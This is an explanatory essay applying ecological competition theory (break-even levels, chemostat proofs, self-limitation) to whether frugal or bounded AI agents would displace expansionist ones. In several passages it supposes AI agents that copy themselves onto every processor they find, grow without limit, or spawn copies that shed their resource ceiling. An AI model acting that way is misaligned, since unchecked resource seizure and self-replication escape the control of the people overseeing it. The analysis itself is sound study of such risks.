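# Resource-ratio competition theory and whether frugal, bounded AI agents outcompete expansionist ones

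## The claim and what its terms mean

Resource-ratio theory predicts which competitors survive when they all depend on the same scarce resources. In the simplest case, where they compete for a single resource, the competitor that can persist at the lowest level of that resource displaces the rest. Ecologists worked this out for organisms such as algae and grassland plants, but the reasoning uses so little biology that some readers have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through their own sequence of actions. The question is whether the agents that need little or the agents that grow fastest would win if many of them competed for a fixed supply of energy, computing power or money.

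The common worry is that an agent that wants only growth will outcompete agents with other aims. It reinvests everything it gains, while they spend part of their gains on those aims, so its share would rise until nothing else remained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if an industrial explosion opens up newly valuable resources, the rewards could go to whoever is most willing to grab them first, and this selection could favour the least conscientious actors.

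People who draw a hopeful lesson from ecology can accept all this for the early stage of competition but not for the late one. Fast growth helps only while there are spare resources to grow on. Once the competitors have drawn the supply down, the survivor is the agent that can still cover its losses on what little remains. If modest agents are the ones with low requirements, they win in the long run.

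Most of the difficulty sits in that "if". Needing little and wanting little are different properties, and the ecological result is about needing.

### Where the theory comes from

The idea that only one competitor can survive on a single shared resource is older than resource-ratio theory. *Competitive Exclusion* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980) traces the first mathematical argument for it to Volterra in 1928. The biologist G. F. Gause supplied the famous data in 1934, from a competition between two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism.

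For decades afterwards, the standard models described competition by its effects. A coefficient measured how strongly one species held back the growth of another, but the models did not explain why. The ecologist David Tilman opened the article that set out his own approach, *Resources* (1980), with this complaint, calling such equations "more descriptive than predictive". The alternative was to model what the competitors eat. Robert MacArthur had published a model of that type in 1972, but warned that fitting a model to each species' feeding habits would lose the generality of the older equations. Ecologists kept working on his model despite this concern. The American Naturalist (2025), introducing a review by Sakarchi and Germain of more than forty years of that work, presents the model as a rare middle ground between simplicity and biological realism.

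Tilman's contribution began with his thesis work. *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman 1999), a lecture he gave in 1997, dates the first experimental demonstration that theory could predict the outcome of competition between species to his own 1976 and 1977 papers on algae. The general treatment followed in the 1980 article and a 1982 book.

Resource-ratio theory owes much of its appeal to its explanation of how competitors coexist. Tilman wanted to know how most lakes can contain many times more species of algae than there are nutrients in short supply. His explanation requires at least two resources. When the ratio in which they are supplied varies from place to place, different species win in different places and a great many can persist, which is why the theory is called "resource-ratio". The hopeful lesson about AI rests instead on the special case of a single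 resource, where the competitor with the lowest requirement wins.

Applying the theory to an economy is at least not strange, since Tilman based his classification of resources on microeconomic theory, which other ecologists had brought into ecology a few years earlier.

### The vocabulary, with two taxi firms

Tilman defines a resource as anything a population consumes that, over some range, makes the population grow faster when more is available. A limiting resource is the one whose scarcity sets how fast the competitors can grow.

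Suppose two taxi firms, Amber and Blue, work in the same town. They charge the same fares, and passengers take whichever cab comes first. Both firms can get all the drivers and fuel they want, so passengers are the limiting resource. The key quantity is the number of people waiting at any moment, because it determines how soon an empty cab finds its next passenger.

A taxi firm's loss rate is the share of its fleet that wears out and is scrapped each year. The firm buys new cabs with its takings, and its maximum growth rate is how fast the fleet expands when passengers are plentiful. Its break-even level, which ecologists write as R* and pronounce "R star", is the number of waiting passengers at which new cabs exactly replace scrapped ones. The fleet grows when more people than that are waiting and shrinks when fewer are.

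Suppose Amber breaks even with twenty people waiting and Blue with ten. While Amber has the town to itself, it adds cabs until only twenty people are waiting. The town is then at an equilibrium, or steady state, in which neither the queue nor the fleet changes. Then Blue arrives with a single cab. Because twenty people waiting is more than Blue needs, it expands, and every cab it adds shortens the queue. Once fewer than twenty people are waiting, Amber can no longer replace the cabs it scraps. The process ends with ten people waiting, a Blue fleet, and no Amber cabs. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the disappearance of every competitor but one from a shared resource. Amber would lose even if it grew faster than Blue when the queue was long, because the queue ends up too short for that advantage to matter.

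In Tilman's later definition, R* is the concentration to which a species growing alone reduces the limiting resource at equilibrium. It measures how much of the resource is left over, not how fast a competitor consumes it or how much a competitor holds. The winner is therefore the competitor that leaves the least for others, so being frugal in this sense does not mean leaving more for rivals. *Competition*, a chapter of lecture notes from Utrecht University, refers to this as the "pessimization principle".

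The other feature is that the firms didn't interfere with each other directly. Blue never blocked an Amber cab, bought up the taxi ranks or lobbied the council for an exclusive licence. Tilman lists this among the critical assumptions of his equations, in which species affect one another only through their use of resources. It is a strong assumption to make about an economy of capable agents.

### Four properties that "frugal" and "expansionist" run together

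In ordinary speech, a frugal agent needs little, wants little, grows slowly and puts little of the resources it takes in toward getting bigger. An expansionist agent is the opposite in all four respects. But an agent can have any one of these properties without the other three.

In the strict sense, a frugal agent is one that needs little, meaning it has a low break-even level. It may still try to acquire as much as it can. For example, a program could be extremely frugal because it can run on cheap processors nobody else bothers with, yet still copy itself onto every one it finds, reinvest whatever it earns and have no stopping point. People who worry about expansionist AI have exactly this kind of program in mind.

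A similar but milder program already exists in the laboratory. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a simulated economy in which language models spend energy on every token (a word or fragment of a word) they generate and gain energy by answering questions correctly. Small models spend less per token. In the competitive version, every agent, small or large, was instructed to maximise its own energy. The small models therefore needed little energy to run, but their instructions set no limit on how much they should acquire.

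A satiable, or bounded, agent stops growing once it holds a fixed quantity of resources, but it is not necessarily frugal. An agent that wants only a thousand servers might run them so wastefully that it fails the first time work becomes scarce. Until it reaches that number, it might also grow as fast as any rival and reinvest everything it earns.

The original theory does not model satiable agents. In Tilman's equations, per-capita growth depends on how much of the resource is available, not on how much the competitor already has, so a species keeps growing whenever the resource is above its break-even level. The rule that the lowest requirement wins is therefore a result about competitors that never have enough, and extending it to satiable agents takes further argument.

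Slow growth also does not imply low need. An agent whose specialised hardware takes two years to build grows slowly however rich the supply, even if it has no upper limit, reinvests all its income and needs a great deal just to maintain itself. Fast growth does not guarantee success in the biological models either. In a version where growth levels off as food becomes plentiful, *Competition* shows that the species with the most births per death under unlimited food can still lose, because the winner is the species that can deplete the food furthest. The winner also need not be the species that builds the largest population when alone. Population size depends partly on how much nutrient each individual holds in its body, which does not affect the break-even level in these models.

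An agent can reinvest a small share of its gains and still have unlimited wants. For example, it could pay nine-tenths of its earnings to an owner and put the remaining tenth into growth forever, with no ceiling on its size. If its earnings are large enough, it will still expand quickly in good times.

This fourth property is logically distinct from the break-even level but affects it, in a way that counts against the hopeful lesson. An agent that gives away half of what it earns must earn twice as much to replace the same losses. It therefore needs a richer supply to sustain itself, which means its break-even level is higher. If two agents are otherwise alike, the one that reinvests everything is more frugal.

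An expansionist agent, defined strictly, turns all its gains into further growth and recognises no upper limit. This definition fixes two of the four properties but leaves need and speed open, so an expansionist agent may be frugal or wasteful. The ecological rule favours it if it is frugal and counts against it if it is wasteful.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

For competition over one resource, the mathematical result at equilibrium is quite firm if the assumptions hold. Other evidence is needed to show that a given group of competitors meets those assumptions and reaches equilibrium before something else determines the outcome.

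Experiments with living organisms help with the first of these gaps. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list controlled competition experiments with bacteria, drifting algae, the small animals that graze on them and land plants, along with field studies in water and on land. The organisms' requirements are set by their physiology rather than chosen by a modeller, so correctly predicting the winner is some evidence for the theory. These experiments test whether competitors with low needs win, but they provide almost no evidence about whether competitors with limited wants do, because an alga does not stop dividing when it reaches a target.

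Economic theory comes closer to describing agents with their own aims. Economists have studied which owners of capital last when each chooses how much to consume and how much to reinvest. In these models, the lowest return at which an owner's wealth does not shrink corresponds to R*. These results are also mathematical and have the same limits, though their assumptions describe markets and choices instead of feeding and death.

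In the baseline competitive simulations of Hansen and colleagues, which used actual software, the three smaller models stayed active for all thirty rounds in every run, while the larger models spent more energy than they gained. This supports frugality only in a narrow sense. The agents could not copy themselves or buy more capacity, so the result shows which models can gain enough energy to keep running, but not which would displace the others. The largest model was also tiny by current standards, at nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

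Some papers also address whether AI systems face this sort of contest at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how biological or artificial systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to their environment. It names training as the most salient such pressure on today's most powerful systems and adds that interaction with other adaptive agents could strengthen selection, especially where agents must compete or cooperate. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the drive to acquire as much as possible is typical of systems that evolved by competing for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which makes them the opposite of selfish or competitive.

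If that is right, expansionist agents may be rare from the start. But this claim is about where motives come from, and computing power would still be scarce. An agent in a market would pay for its computing power by being useful, so selection for usefulness could itself become competition for a limited supply. Arguments of this kind can give reasons to doubt particular assumptions of the ecological model, but they cannot be used to determine the break-even levels of agents that nobody has built yet.

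## Mathematical theory: why the lowest requirement wins

A competitor's break-even level depends on how its growth responds to scarcity and on how fast it loses what it has built up. Ecologists usually study both in a chemostat, a laboratory vessel that receives fresh nutrient solution at a steady rate and drains its mixture at the same rate. The outflow carries away organisms as well as unused nutrient, so a species persists only if it multiplies at least as fast as it is removed. The chemostat equations don't require the competitors to be alive. Rapaport and Veruete (2017), in *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat*, point out that the equations serve as a fairly general model of consumers and resources.

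### Deriving the break-even level

Let R stand for the amount of unused resource. When R is small, a little more of it speeds growth almost in proportion. When R is large, the competitor already grows about as fast as it can and more makes hardly any difference. The usual curve with this shape bears the name of the microbiologist Jacques Monod:

growth rate = μR / (K + R)

Here μ is the maximum growth rate, and K is the resource level at which growth reaches half of μ. If the competitor loses a share m of its stock each day, its stock N changes at the rate

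dN/dt = N × [μR / (K + R) − m]

The stock holds steady when the bracket equals zero, which means μR / (K + R) = m. Multiplying both sides by K + R gives μR = mK + mR. Collecting the terms in R gives R(μ − m) = mK, and so

R* = Km / (μ − m)

*A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (Ryabov and Blasius, 2011) gives the formula in this form. It applies only when μ exceeds m, because a competitor whose loss rate is greater than its maximum growth rate dies out however much of the resource is supplied.

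The formula counts against the hope that frugal agents win because they grow slowly. The maximum growth rate is in the denominator, so if two agents have the same K and the same loss rate, the faster grower has the lower R* and wins at equilibrium. A slower agent can win only if a smaller K or a smaller loss rate more than makes up for its slower growth.

The resource needs an equation too. If S is the level at which it would stand with nobody consuming it, and D is the rate at which the inflow renews it, then

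dR/dt = D(S − R) − total uptake by all competitors

The competitors meet only here. Each one's growth depends on R, and each one lowers R for the others.

### A worked example with two agents

In this invented example, an expansionist agent has μ = 1.0 per day and K = 10, while a frugal agent has μ = 0.5 per day and K = 1. Both lose a tenth of their stock each day. "Expansionist" here refers to the faster grower, but both agents reinvest everything and neither has a stopping point. Modeling an agent with limited wants would require a different equation.

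With the resource at 100, the expansionist's stock grows by 0.81 a day after losses and the frugal agent's by only 0.40. Their break-even levels fall the other way round:

- expansionist: R* = 10 × 0.1 / (1.0 − 0.1) = 1.11
- frugal: R* = 1 × 0.1 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25

If the expansionist has the whole supply to itself, it settles at a point that leaves 1.11 units of resource unused. A tiny amount of the frugal agent arriving then grows at 0.5 × 1.11 / 2.11, or about 0.26 a day. Subtracting losses of 0.1 leaves a gain of about 0.16 a day, which doubles its stock about every four days and multiplies it by a million in about 85 days. This rate holds only while the frugal agent is too rare to draw down the resource. In the opposite case, the expansionist arrives after the frugal agent has settled and left 0.25 units. It grows at 0.02 a day against losses of 0.1, so it shrinks by about 0.08 a day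 and cannot establish itself.

This is the invasion argument. It has the same structure as the story of the two taxi firms, in which Blue could enter Amber's town but Amber could not have entered Blue's.

When both agents start with equal stock, the expansionist leads at first and the frugal agent overtakes it later. Suppose each begins with one unit of stock, with S = 100 and D = 0.1, and each unit of resource makes one unit of stock. In a numerical solution of the equations, the expansionist holds about nine-tenths of all stock after six days. By then the two agents have drawn the resource down to about 3, a level at which the frugal agent grows faster, and its share begins to rise. It catches up after roughly three weeks and holds 99 per cent of all stock after about two and a half months. The unit of time is arbitrary, so if the rates were per year instead of per day, the frugal agent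 would need about two decades to catch up.

### From the invasion argument to a proof

The invasion argument covers only a rare newcomer facing a resident that has already settled. It does not show what happens when several competitors all start with substantial stocks, and it does not rule out those stocks cycling forever.

Rapaport and Veruete credit the first full proof to Hsu, Hubbell and Waltman in 1977. It applies to any number of competitors with Monod growth curves, a constant inflow and the same loss rate for all. If the lowest R* is below the supply level S and the competitor with that R* is present at the start, even in a tiny amount, the system converges to a state in which only that competitor survives and R equals its R*. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as the system changes, to show that the system must settle where that quantity is lowest.

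Rapaport and Veruete's own proof is more elementary and makes it clearer why the rule holds. In the example, the outflow removes stock and unused resource at the same rate, so their total settles at 100, and any growth in the combined stock then lowers R. Both agents grow when R is above 1.11, which lowers it, and both shrink when R is below 0.25, which raises it. R therefore ends up between 0.25 and 1.11, within a small margin, and stays there. In that range, R is above the frugal agent's break-even level but below the expansionist's, so the ratio of expansionist to frugal stock falls exponentially. With more than two competitors, the same reasoning rules out the one with the highest R*, then the next highest, until one remains.

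The proof allows other species to dominate before the eventual winner takes over. Growth curves can cross, sometimes more than once, and Rapaport and Veruete note that one species may lead for a while, or several may take turns.

By their account, the theorem was extended beyond the 1977 assumptions in stages. Hsu allowed unequal loss rates in 1978, still with Monod curves. Armstrong and McGehee allowed any rising growth curve in 1980, but only for particular starting conditions, and Butler and Wolkowicz removed that restriction in 1985. Wolkowicz and Lu then combined more general curves with unequal loss rates in *Global Dynamics of a Mathematical Model of Competition in the Chemostat* (1992), under some technical conditions. Whether the theorem holds for any rising curves with any loss rates was still an open problem in 2017.

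Sari (2010), in *Competitive exclusion for chemostat equations with variable yields*, treats competitors whose growth is not proportional to their resource uptake. *Global dynamics of the chemostat with variable yields* adds unequal loss rates and growth curves that can turn downward. The result is still that only the competitor with the lowest break-even level survives, again under extra technical conditions. The rule therefore does not depend on the Monod curve. For agents that do follow Monod curves, each with its own constant loss rate, the 1978 theorem is enough.

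### How the loss rate can reverse the ranking

R* is not a fixed trait of an agent like its weight. It depends on the loss rate, and the order of two agents can change when the loss rate does. The same two invented agents have these break-even levels when both face the same losses:

| Loss rate (per day) | Expansionist's R* | Frugal agent's R* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.11 | frugal |
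| 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.25 | frugal |
| 0.30 | 4.29 | 1.50 | frugal |
| 0.40 | 6.67 | 4.00 | frugal |
| 0.45 | 8.18 | 9.00 | expansionist |
| 0.48 | 9.23 | 24.00 | expansionist |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | none | expansionist |

The winner switches from the frugal agent to the expansionist at a loss rate of about 0.44. The two growth curves cross at R = 8, where both agents grow at 0.44 a day before losses. The frugal agent grows faster below that resource level, and the expansionist grows faster above it. At higher loss rates, an agent can replace its losses only at resource levels above 8, where the expansionist has the advantage. At a loss rate of 0.5, the frugal agent cannot persist even alone, because its growth rate cannot exceed 0.5.

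At very low loss rates, R* is close to mK/μ, so the agent with the smallest ratio of K to μ wins. As the loss rate rises, the maximum growth rate matters more. Whether an agent is "frugal" therefore depends on the loss rate. In an economy, rapid obsolescence works like a high loss rate. If new hardware makes old hardware worthless within months, the agent with the higher maximum growth rate may win, even at equilibrium with a constant supply.

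Unequal losses can produce the same reversal. Suppose the frugal agent still loses 10% of its stock each day, but the expansionist has made its equipment more durable. Once the expansionist's losses fall below about 2.4% a day, its R* drops below the frugal agent's 0.25 and it wins. It wins because it has less to replace, not because it has become better at living on scarce resources.

### What the winner uses, and how well it uses it

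The winner leaves the least for others. In the example, with the supply level at 100, the frugal agent leaves 0.25 units unused and turns the other 99.75 into its own stock. When the expansionist had the supply to itself, it left 1.11 units and held 98.89. Replacing the expansionist with the frugal agent therefore leaves everyone else less than a quarter of what was left before. AI agents that were frugal in this sense would not leave energy or computing power free for other purposes.

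Nor does a low R* imply efficient use. A simpler model, in which growth rises in a straight line with the resource, makes the distinction easier to see. Each unit of stock takes up the resource at a rate a × R and converts a fraction e of it into new stock, with losses at rate d. Growth balances loss when e × a × R = d, so

R* = d / (e × a)

Conversion and speed of uptake affect R* only through their product. In another invented pair, both agents have losses of 0.1 a day. A thrifty agent converts 80 per cent of what it takes but takes it slowly (e = 0.8, a = 0.1), and a wasteful agent converts 20 per cent but takes it fast (e = 0.2, a = 0.6). The wasteful agent wins because its R* is 0.83, lower than the thrifty agent's 1.25.

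With the same supply as before (S = 100, D = 0.1), the thrifty agent alone would have maintained a stock of 79 units. The wasteful winner maintains about 20 while consuming slightly more of the resource, so competition has cut the total stock by three-quarters.

If two agents take up electricity equally fast, the one that converts it more efficiently has the lower R* and wins. But an agent that gets the most out of each unit of electricity can still lose to one that acquires electricity faster. "Efficient agents win" is reliably true only if "efficient" means having a low R*, in which case it restates the rule.

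### Two resources, and why the theory speaks of ratios

With two scarce resources, there may be no single lowest requirement, because one competitor can need less of the first and another less of the second. Tilman handled this case with a graph that plots the amount of one resource against the amount of the other.

Each species has a zero-growth line on this graph, formally its zero net growth isocline, which joins all the resource combinations at which the species exactly replaces its losses. The species declines on the side nearer the origin and grows on the other side. If both resources are essential, meaning that neither can substitute for the other, the line is L-shaped because growth depends only on the scarcer resource.

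The supply point marks the amounts of the two resources that would be present with no consumers. Each species has a consumption vector, an arrow whose slope shows the ratio in which it takes up the resources. Consumption pulls the resource levels down along this arrow, while supply pulls them back towards the supply point. When a species lives alone, the resource levels settle at the point on its zero-growth line where the two pulls cancel.

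If one species' zero-growth line lies entirely inside the other's, nearer the origin, that species wins wherever either can live, as under the one-resource rule. If the lines cross, both species can hold steady at the combination of resources where they meet. In Tilman's analysis, for the two to stay together, each must consume proportionately more of the resource that more limits its own growth. A species that becomes too common then mainly depletes the resource it is shortest of, which slows its own growth before it harms its rival. Tilman adds the milder condition that small changes in resource availability shift each species' consumption only slightly.

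Even then, coexistence requires the right supply of resources. Tilman measured competition for phosphate and silicate between two diatoms (single-celled algae with silica shells), *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, at a loss rate of 0.25 a day. Their zero-growth lines cross at 1.9 micromoles of silicate and 0.2 of phosphate per litre. At that point silicate limits *Asterionella*, which takes up 87 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, and phosphate limits *Cyclotella*, which takes up only 6.2. The crossing is stable because each species consumes proportionately more of the nutrient that limits it.

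The two species coexist if the supply beyond the crossing point has a silicate-to-phosphate ratio between 6.2 and 87. For example, let the supplied phosphate be 1.2 micromoles per litre, one more than at the crossing. The arithmetic then gives three outcomes:

- below 8.1 micromoles of supplied silicate, *Cyclotella* excludes *Asterionella*;
- between 8.1 and 88.9, both persist;
- above 88.9, *Asterionella* excludes *Cyclotella*.

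At 40 micromoles of silicate, *Asterionella* would end up taking about two-fifths of the available phosphate and *Cyclotella* the rest. The algae's properties are the same in all these outcomes, and only the ratio in which the nutrients are supplied changes.

Swapping the two consumption vectors makes the crossing unstable. Each species then mostly consumes the resource that limits its rival, and where both could otherwise live, which one survives depends on the starting conditions. Tilman uses the terms hoarding and luxury consumption for taking more of the less limiting resource than a species needs, and suggests that this may be an important competitive strategy. A species that hoards can exclude a rival from places where the two would coexist if the hoarder consumed resources only in proportion to its needs.

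Coexistence also depends on the type of resource. If two resources are perfect substitutes and competitors consume them in proportion to their abundance, Tilman finds that the region of coexistence shrinks to a line on the graph. Computing chips and electricity are essential resources in his sense, whereas supplies of electricity from two power stations are close to perfect substitutes. So an economy short of both chips and electricity could support two kinds of agent, one limited by chips and the other by electricity, and the supply ratio would determine whether either drove out the other. Adding a second power station would not let two kinds of agent coexist in this way.

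A well-mixed habitat with two resources and a fixed supply point still supports at most two species. In Tilman's model, more can coexist if supply varies from place to place. His example has five species competing for two essential resources, and their ranking as competitors for one is the exact reverse of their ranking for the other. A habitat that is patchy enough has suitable spots for all five. When the habitat is fairly poor, the same amount of patchiness covers more of the supply conditions under which species coexist, so he predicted that diversity would be greatest at moderately low supply.

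Tilman's graphical condition for stable coexistence is necessary but not sufficient when substitutable resources slow each other's uptake. Pilyugin, Reeves and Narang (2004) showed in *Predicting stability of mixed microbial cultures from single species experiments* that a steady state can meet the condition and still give way to oscillations. This slowing of uptake is common in bacteria. For example, they cite data showing that *Escherichia coli* stops taking up fumarate altogether once glucose becomes available.

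### The assumptions behind the rule

The single-resource rule requires five things to hold:

- constant supply: S and D do not change;
- good mixing: every competitor faces the same R;
- fixed traits: μ and K stay as they are;
- no interference: rivals affect one another only through R;
- steady losses: each competitor's m is constant.

Fluctuating supply can help the faster grower survive or give it an advantage, even if the average supply is unchanged. Fluctuating losses can have a similar effect. In *A mathematical model of the chemostat with periodic washout rate*, Butler, Hsu and Waltman varied the outflow rate in a regular cycle. They found conditions under which exclusion still occurs and others under which the competitors coexist.

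The rule fails more seriously when the loss rate depends on population size. In *A modified chemostat exhibiting competitive exclusion "reversal"*, Griffin, Lathrop and Parshad (2023) changed how part of the weakest competitor's population leaves the chemostat. The modified removal rises less than in proportion to the population, so each individual's risk of removal falls as the population grows. The species dies out in finite time if it starts small, but from a sufficiently large start it can exclude every stronger rival. In effect its R* falls as it grows, so it can't be ranked by a single value. An agent that needs fewer resources per unit of equipment for protection and maintenance at larger scale would have the same advantage, and being big early could then matter more than needing little.

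Direct interference can also make the outcome depend on where the system starts. In *Analysis and operating diagram of an interspecific density-dependent model* (Mtar and Fekih-Salem, 2024), two species compete for food, and the density of each also directly affects the other's growth. At most one species survives, as in the classical model, but under some conditions the starting state determines which one, so the species with the lowest food requirement does not always win.

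Poor mixing weakens the rule in another way. Ryabov and Blasius modelled a water column with light coming from above and nutrient from below. A resident species lowers both resources unevenly around the depth where it lives, so a newcomer can survive at a different depth. The newcomer's success depends on its own requirements and on how steep the resource gradients created by the resident's consumption are. In their model, a species with a different growth rate, mortality or ability to spread can coexist with a competitor that has lower requirements, or even displace it. Conditions that would produce stable coexistence in a mixed vessel can make the outcome in the column depend on which species arrived first, and vice versa.

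It is reasonable to assume fixed traits for algae over a few weeks, but doubtful for software, which agents can copy and rewrite. If the expansionist in the worked example copied whatever lets the frugal agent cope with scarcity, its K would fall from 10 to 1 while its μ stayed at 1.0, and its R* would drop to 0.11. That is less than half the frugal agent's 0.25, so the expansionist would win at equilibrium as well as early on.

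## Mathematical theory: what happens when an agent stops at enough

Neither agent in the worked example has a stopping point, so the frugal agent ends with 99.75 of the 100 units. If it stopped at a fixed amount, more of the resource would remain, and that level determines which rivals can coexist with it.

### The worked example with a ceiling

Suppose the frugal agent stops growing at 50 units of stock, measured by the resource that went into it. It then draws only the 5 units a day needed to replace its losses. The other values are the same as before. The break-even levels are 0.25 for the frugal agent and 1.11 for the expansionist, the supply level is 100, and the renewal and loss rates are both 0.1. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

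When alone, the capped agent leaves half the supply unused. With the resource at 50, the inflow is 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 5 units a day, exactly what the agent draws. An expansionist that can persist at a resource level of only 1.11 can therefore enter, and its stock at first grows at a rate of about 0.73 per day after losses. It stops growing when the resource has fallen to 1.11. The inflow is then 9.89 units a day, of which the frugal agent takes 5. The remaining 4.89 support an expansionist stock of 48.9 units.

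The frugal agent keeps its stock of 50 because, at a resource level of 1.11, it could grow at 0.26 a day and needs only 0.1 to cover its losses. The order of arrival matters little. If both agents start with equal stock, as in the earlier run, a ceiling of 50 stops the frugal agent at about the time it catches up with the expansionist.

The frugal agent can keep the expansionist out only by holding the resource below 1.11, which requires a ceiling above about 98.9 units. That ceiling is within one per cent of what the agent would hold without one, so almost any ceiling low enough to constrain it lets the expansionist in.

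If the traits are reversed, the agent with the R* of 1.11 has the ceiling and the agent with the R* of 0.25 has none. The unbounded agent grows until the resource falls to 0.25, where the capped agent can't replace what it loses. The capped agent's stock then shrinks by nearly 8 per cent a day, halving about every nine days. A lower ceiling would not help, because the capped agent could not maintain even a single unit at that resource level.

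The table gives the final state for each combination. Where both agents have ceilings, the second one wants 30 units.

| Agent with R* = 0.25 | Agent with R* = 1.11 | First agent holds | Second agent holds | Resource left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no ceiling | no ceiling | 99.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| no ceiling | ceiling of 50 | 99.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ceiling of 50 | no ceiling | 50 | 48.9 | 1.11 |
| ceiling of 50 | ceiling of 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

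A low resource requirement protects an agent from being displaced, but a frugal agent displaces an expansionist only if its own wants are unlimited. If its wants are limited, it survives alongside an expansionist that takes nearly all the remaining resources. No row of the table supports the hopeful lesson, which requires an agent with both a low requirement and limited wants to drive the expansionist out.

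One agent's restraint also does little to keep resources free for other purposes. When only the frugal agent has a ceiling, the two agents together hold 98.9 units, compared with 99.75 for a frugal agent alone with no ceiling. A substantial amount stays unused only when every agent has a ceiling, and only until an agent without one arrives.

### What theorists have proved about self-limitation

In 1969 Francisco Ayala reported that two species of fruit fly could coexist on one limiting resource, contrary to the exclusion rule, and theorists looked for an explanation. One proposed explanation was that members of the same species interfere with each other. A species whose members do this limits its own growth as it becomes common, much as a satiable agent does, though for very different reasons.

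De Leenheer, Angeli and Sontag (2003), in *Crowding effects promote coexistence in the chemostat*, added this effect to the standard equations as an extra source of deaths. In the notation used earlier, with f(R) for the growth curve, each species follows

dN/dt = N × [f(R) − m − aN]

The new term aN makes a species' loss rate rise with its own stock, and the constant a sets how strongly. A crowded species therefore needs a richer supply than a sparse one to break even. De Leenheer and colleagues showed that the competitors coexist if the crowding effects are large enough. They also gave a condition for "almost-global" stability, meaning that practically every starting point leads to the same steady state.

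Their proof of coexistence required strong crowding in every species. Fekih Salem (2015), in *Competition model of n species for a single resource*, found that this asks for more than is necessary. With two species, only the one with the lower break-even level has to limit itself. Call it species 1. The two then persist together exactly when

S > R*₂ + (uptake of species 1 when R = R*₂) / D

The right-hand side is the amount of unused resource species 2 needs plus the amount species 1 removes from the supply. For the capped agent, the same sum is 1.11 + 5/0.1 = 51.1, well below the supply level of 100. The cap protects rivals only if the supply is large enough for the frugal agent to reach it. At a supply level of 40, the frugal agent would never reach its cap of 50. It would keep growing until it held 39.75 units and would exclude the expansionist, just as an unbounded agent would.

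The slides also cover the reverse case, in which self-limitation in the least efficient species has no effect on whether all the species coexist, because that species wasn't excluding the others. Three or more competitors can all coexist only if every species except the least efficient limits itself and the resource supply is large enough. *Competition for a single resource and coexistence of several species* (Abdellatif, Fekih-Salem and Sari, 2016) gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for any number of species, allowing each its own removal rate.

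*Coexistence in competition models with density-dependent mortality* (Ruan, Ardito and colleagues, 2007) models two consumers of a living prey whose density would be 3 if nobody ate it. Its parameters imply that the stronger consumer breaks even at a prey density of 0.91 and the weaker at 1.15. Without crowding, the stronger one wins. When the model includes a modest crowding term for the stronger consumer alone, both persist, but the stronger is rarer, with a density of 0.82 compared with 1.88 for the weaker. The prey settles at 1.15, the weaker consumer's break-even level, because the stronger consumer no longer pushes it lower.

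They also cite earlier simulations by Kuang and colleagues in which a consumer without crowding eliminated a self-limited one with a higher break-even level. This is a biological example of the case in the second row of the table.

Crowding can also work through feeding instead of death. In Cantrell, Cosner and Ruan (2004), in *Intraspecific interference and consumer-resource dynamics*, members of one species slow each other's feeding, while the other species has no such limit. The proof that both persist rests on two conditions, each of which has a counterpart in the capped example:

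- The self-limited species, living alone, must leave the resource above the other's break-even level. The capped agent leaves 50, and the expansionist needs 1.11.
- The self-limited species must be able to grow when the resource is at that break-even level. At 1.11 the frugal agent can grow at 0.26 a day against losses of 0.1.

When both species persist at a steady state, the unlimited species alone sets the resource level, as the expansionist does in the example. This suggests that in a larger population, if the supply exceeds what the satiable agents want, the most frugal unbounded agent would drive out the other unbounded ones and set the resource level. Every satiable agent that can sustain itself below that level would keep the amount it wants, and the other satiable agents would disappear.

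Lobry and Harmand (2006), in *A new hypothesis to explain the coexistence of n species*, assumed that a species' growth and resource uptake both fall as it becomes denser. This comes closest to an agent that stops drawing resources once it is satisfied. Any number of species can coexist under this assumption if the supply level exceeds the highest break-even level among them plus the stock that the others would hold at that level. The system then reaches the same steady state from every start in which all the species are present. In a simulation of four species without self-limitation, the species with the lowest break-even level won, although two of the losers had higher maximum growth rates. With self-limitation, none excluded the rest.

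Lobry and Harmand offered a working hypothesis, which still needed experimental tests, that the effect comes from the geometry of cell clumps. The outer cells intercept the food and the inner ones starve, so a larger clump grows more slowly for its size. Frenkel, McDonald and colleagues later reported a related effect in laboratory yeast in *Crowded growth leads to the spontaneous evolution of semistable coexistence*. Diversity arose during the experiment, and avoiding crowding allowed it to persist.

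None of these organisms chooses to stop, but the proofs also apply to satiable agents because the equations contain only rates of growth, loss and uptake, regardless of what produces those rates. The proofs give no reason to expect that an agent will have a ceiling or keep one. Economists face a similar question about owners with a target level of wealth.

### What the ceiling has to cover

At 50 units, the capped agent in the example stops growing and cuts its consumption to what maintenance requires. The cut in consumption matters more to its rival. If the agent held its stock at 50 but kept consuming as fast as it could, spending the surplus on whatever it valued, the resource would settle at about 0.66, too low for the expansionist to enter. The expansionist could enter against an agent consuming at full speed only if that agent held fewer than about 38 units. So an agent could be content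 with a fixed number of servers and still exclude its rivals by running those servers on all the electricity it could get.

The ceiling must also cover the agent's offshoots. If the frugal agent makes one copy of itself and each has a ceiling of 50 units, their combined ceiling is 100. Together they draw the resource down to 0.25 and exclude the expansionist, as a single unbounded agent would. Likewise, a bacterium takes in only so much food, but its species has no ceiling because bacteria divide. Software copies easily, so a limit on each copy doesn't limit the total unless something also limits the number of copies.

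A copy that loses the ceiling altogether is a harder problem, because it keeps growing after the other agents have stopped. If one appears when the frugal agent holds its 50, the expansionist holds 48.9 and the resource stands at 1.11, the copy gains about 0.16 a day after losses. It expands until the resource falls to 0.25 and the expansionist is gone. The original can just persist because its break-even level is the same as the copy's, but a copy with a slightly lower requirement would displace it too. Coexistence of this kind therefore depends on every descendant keeping the limit, even though dropping it is an advantage.

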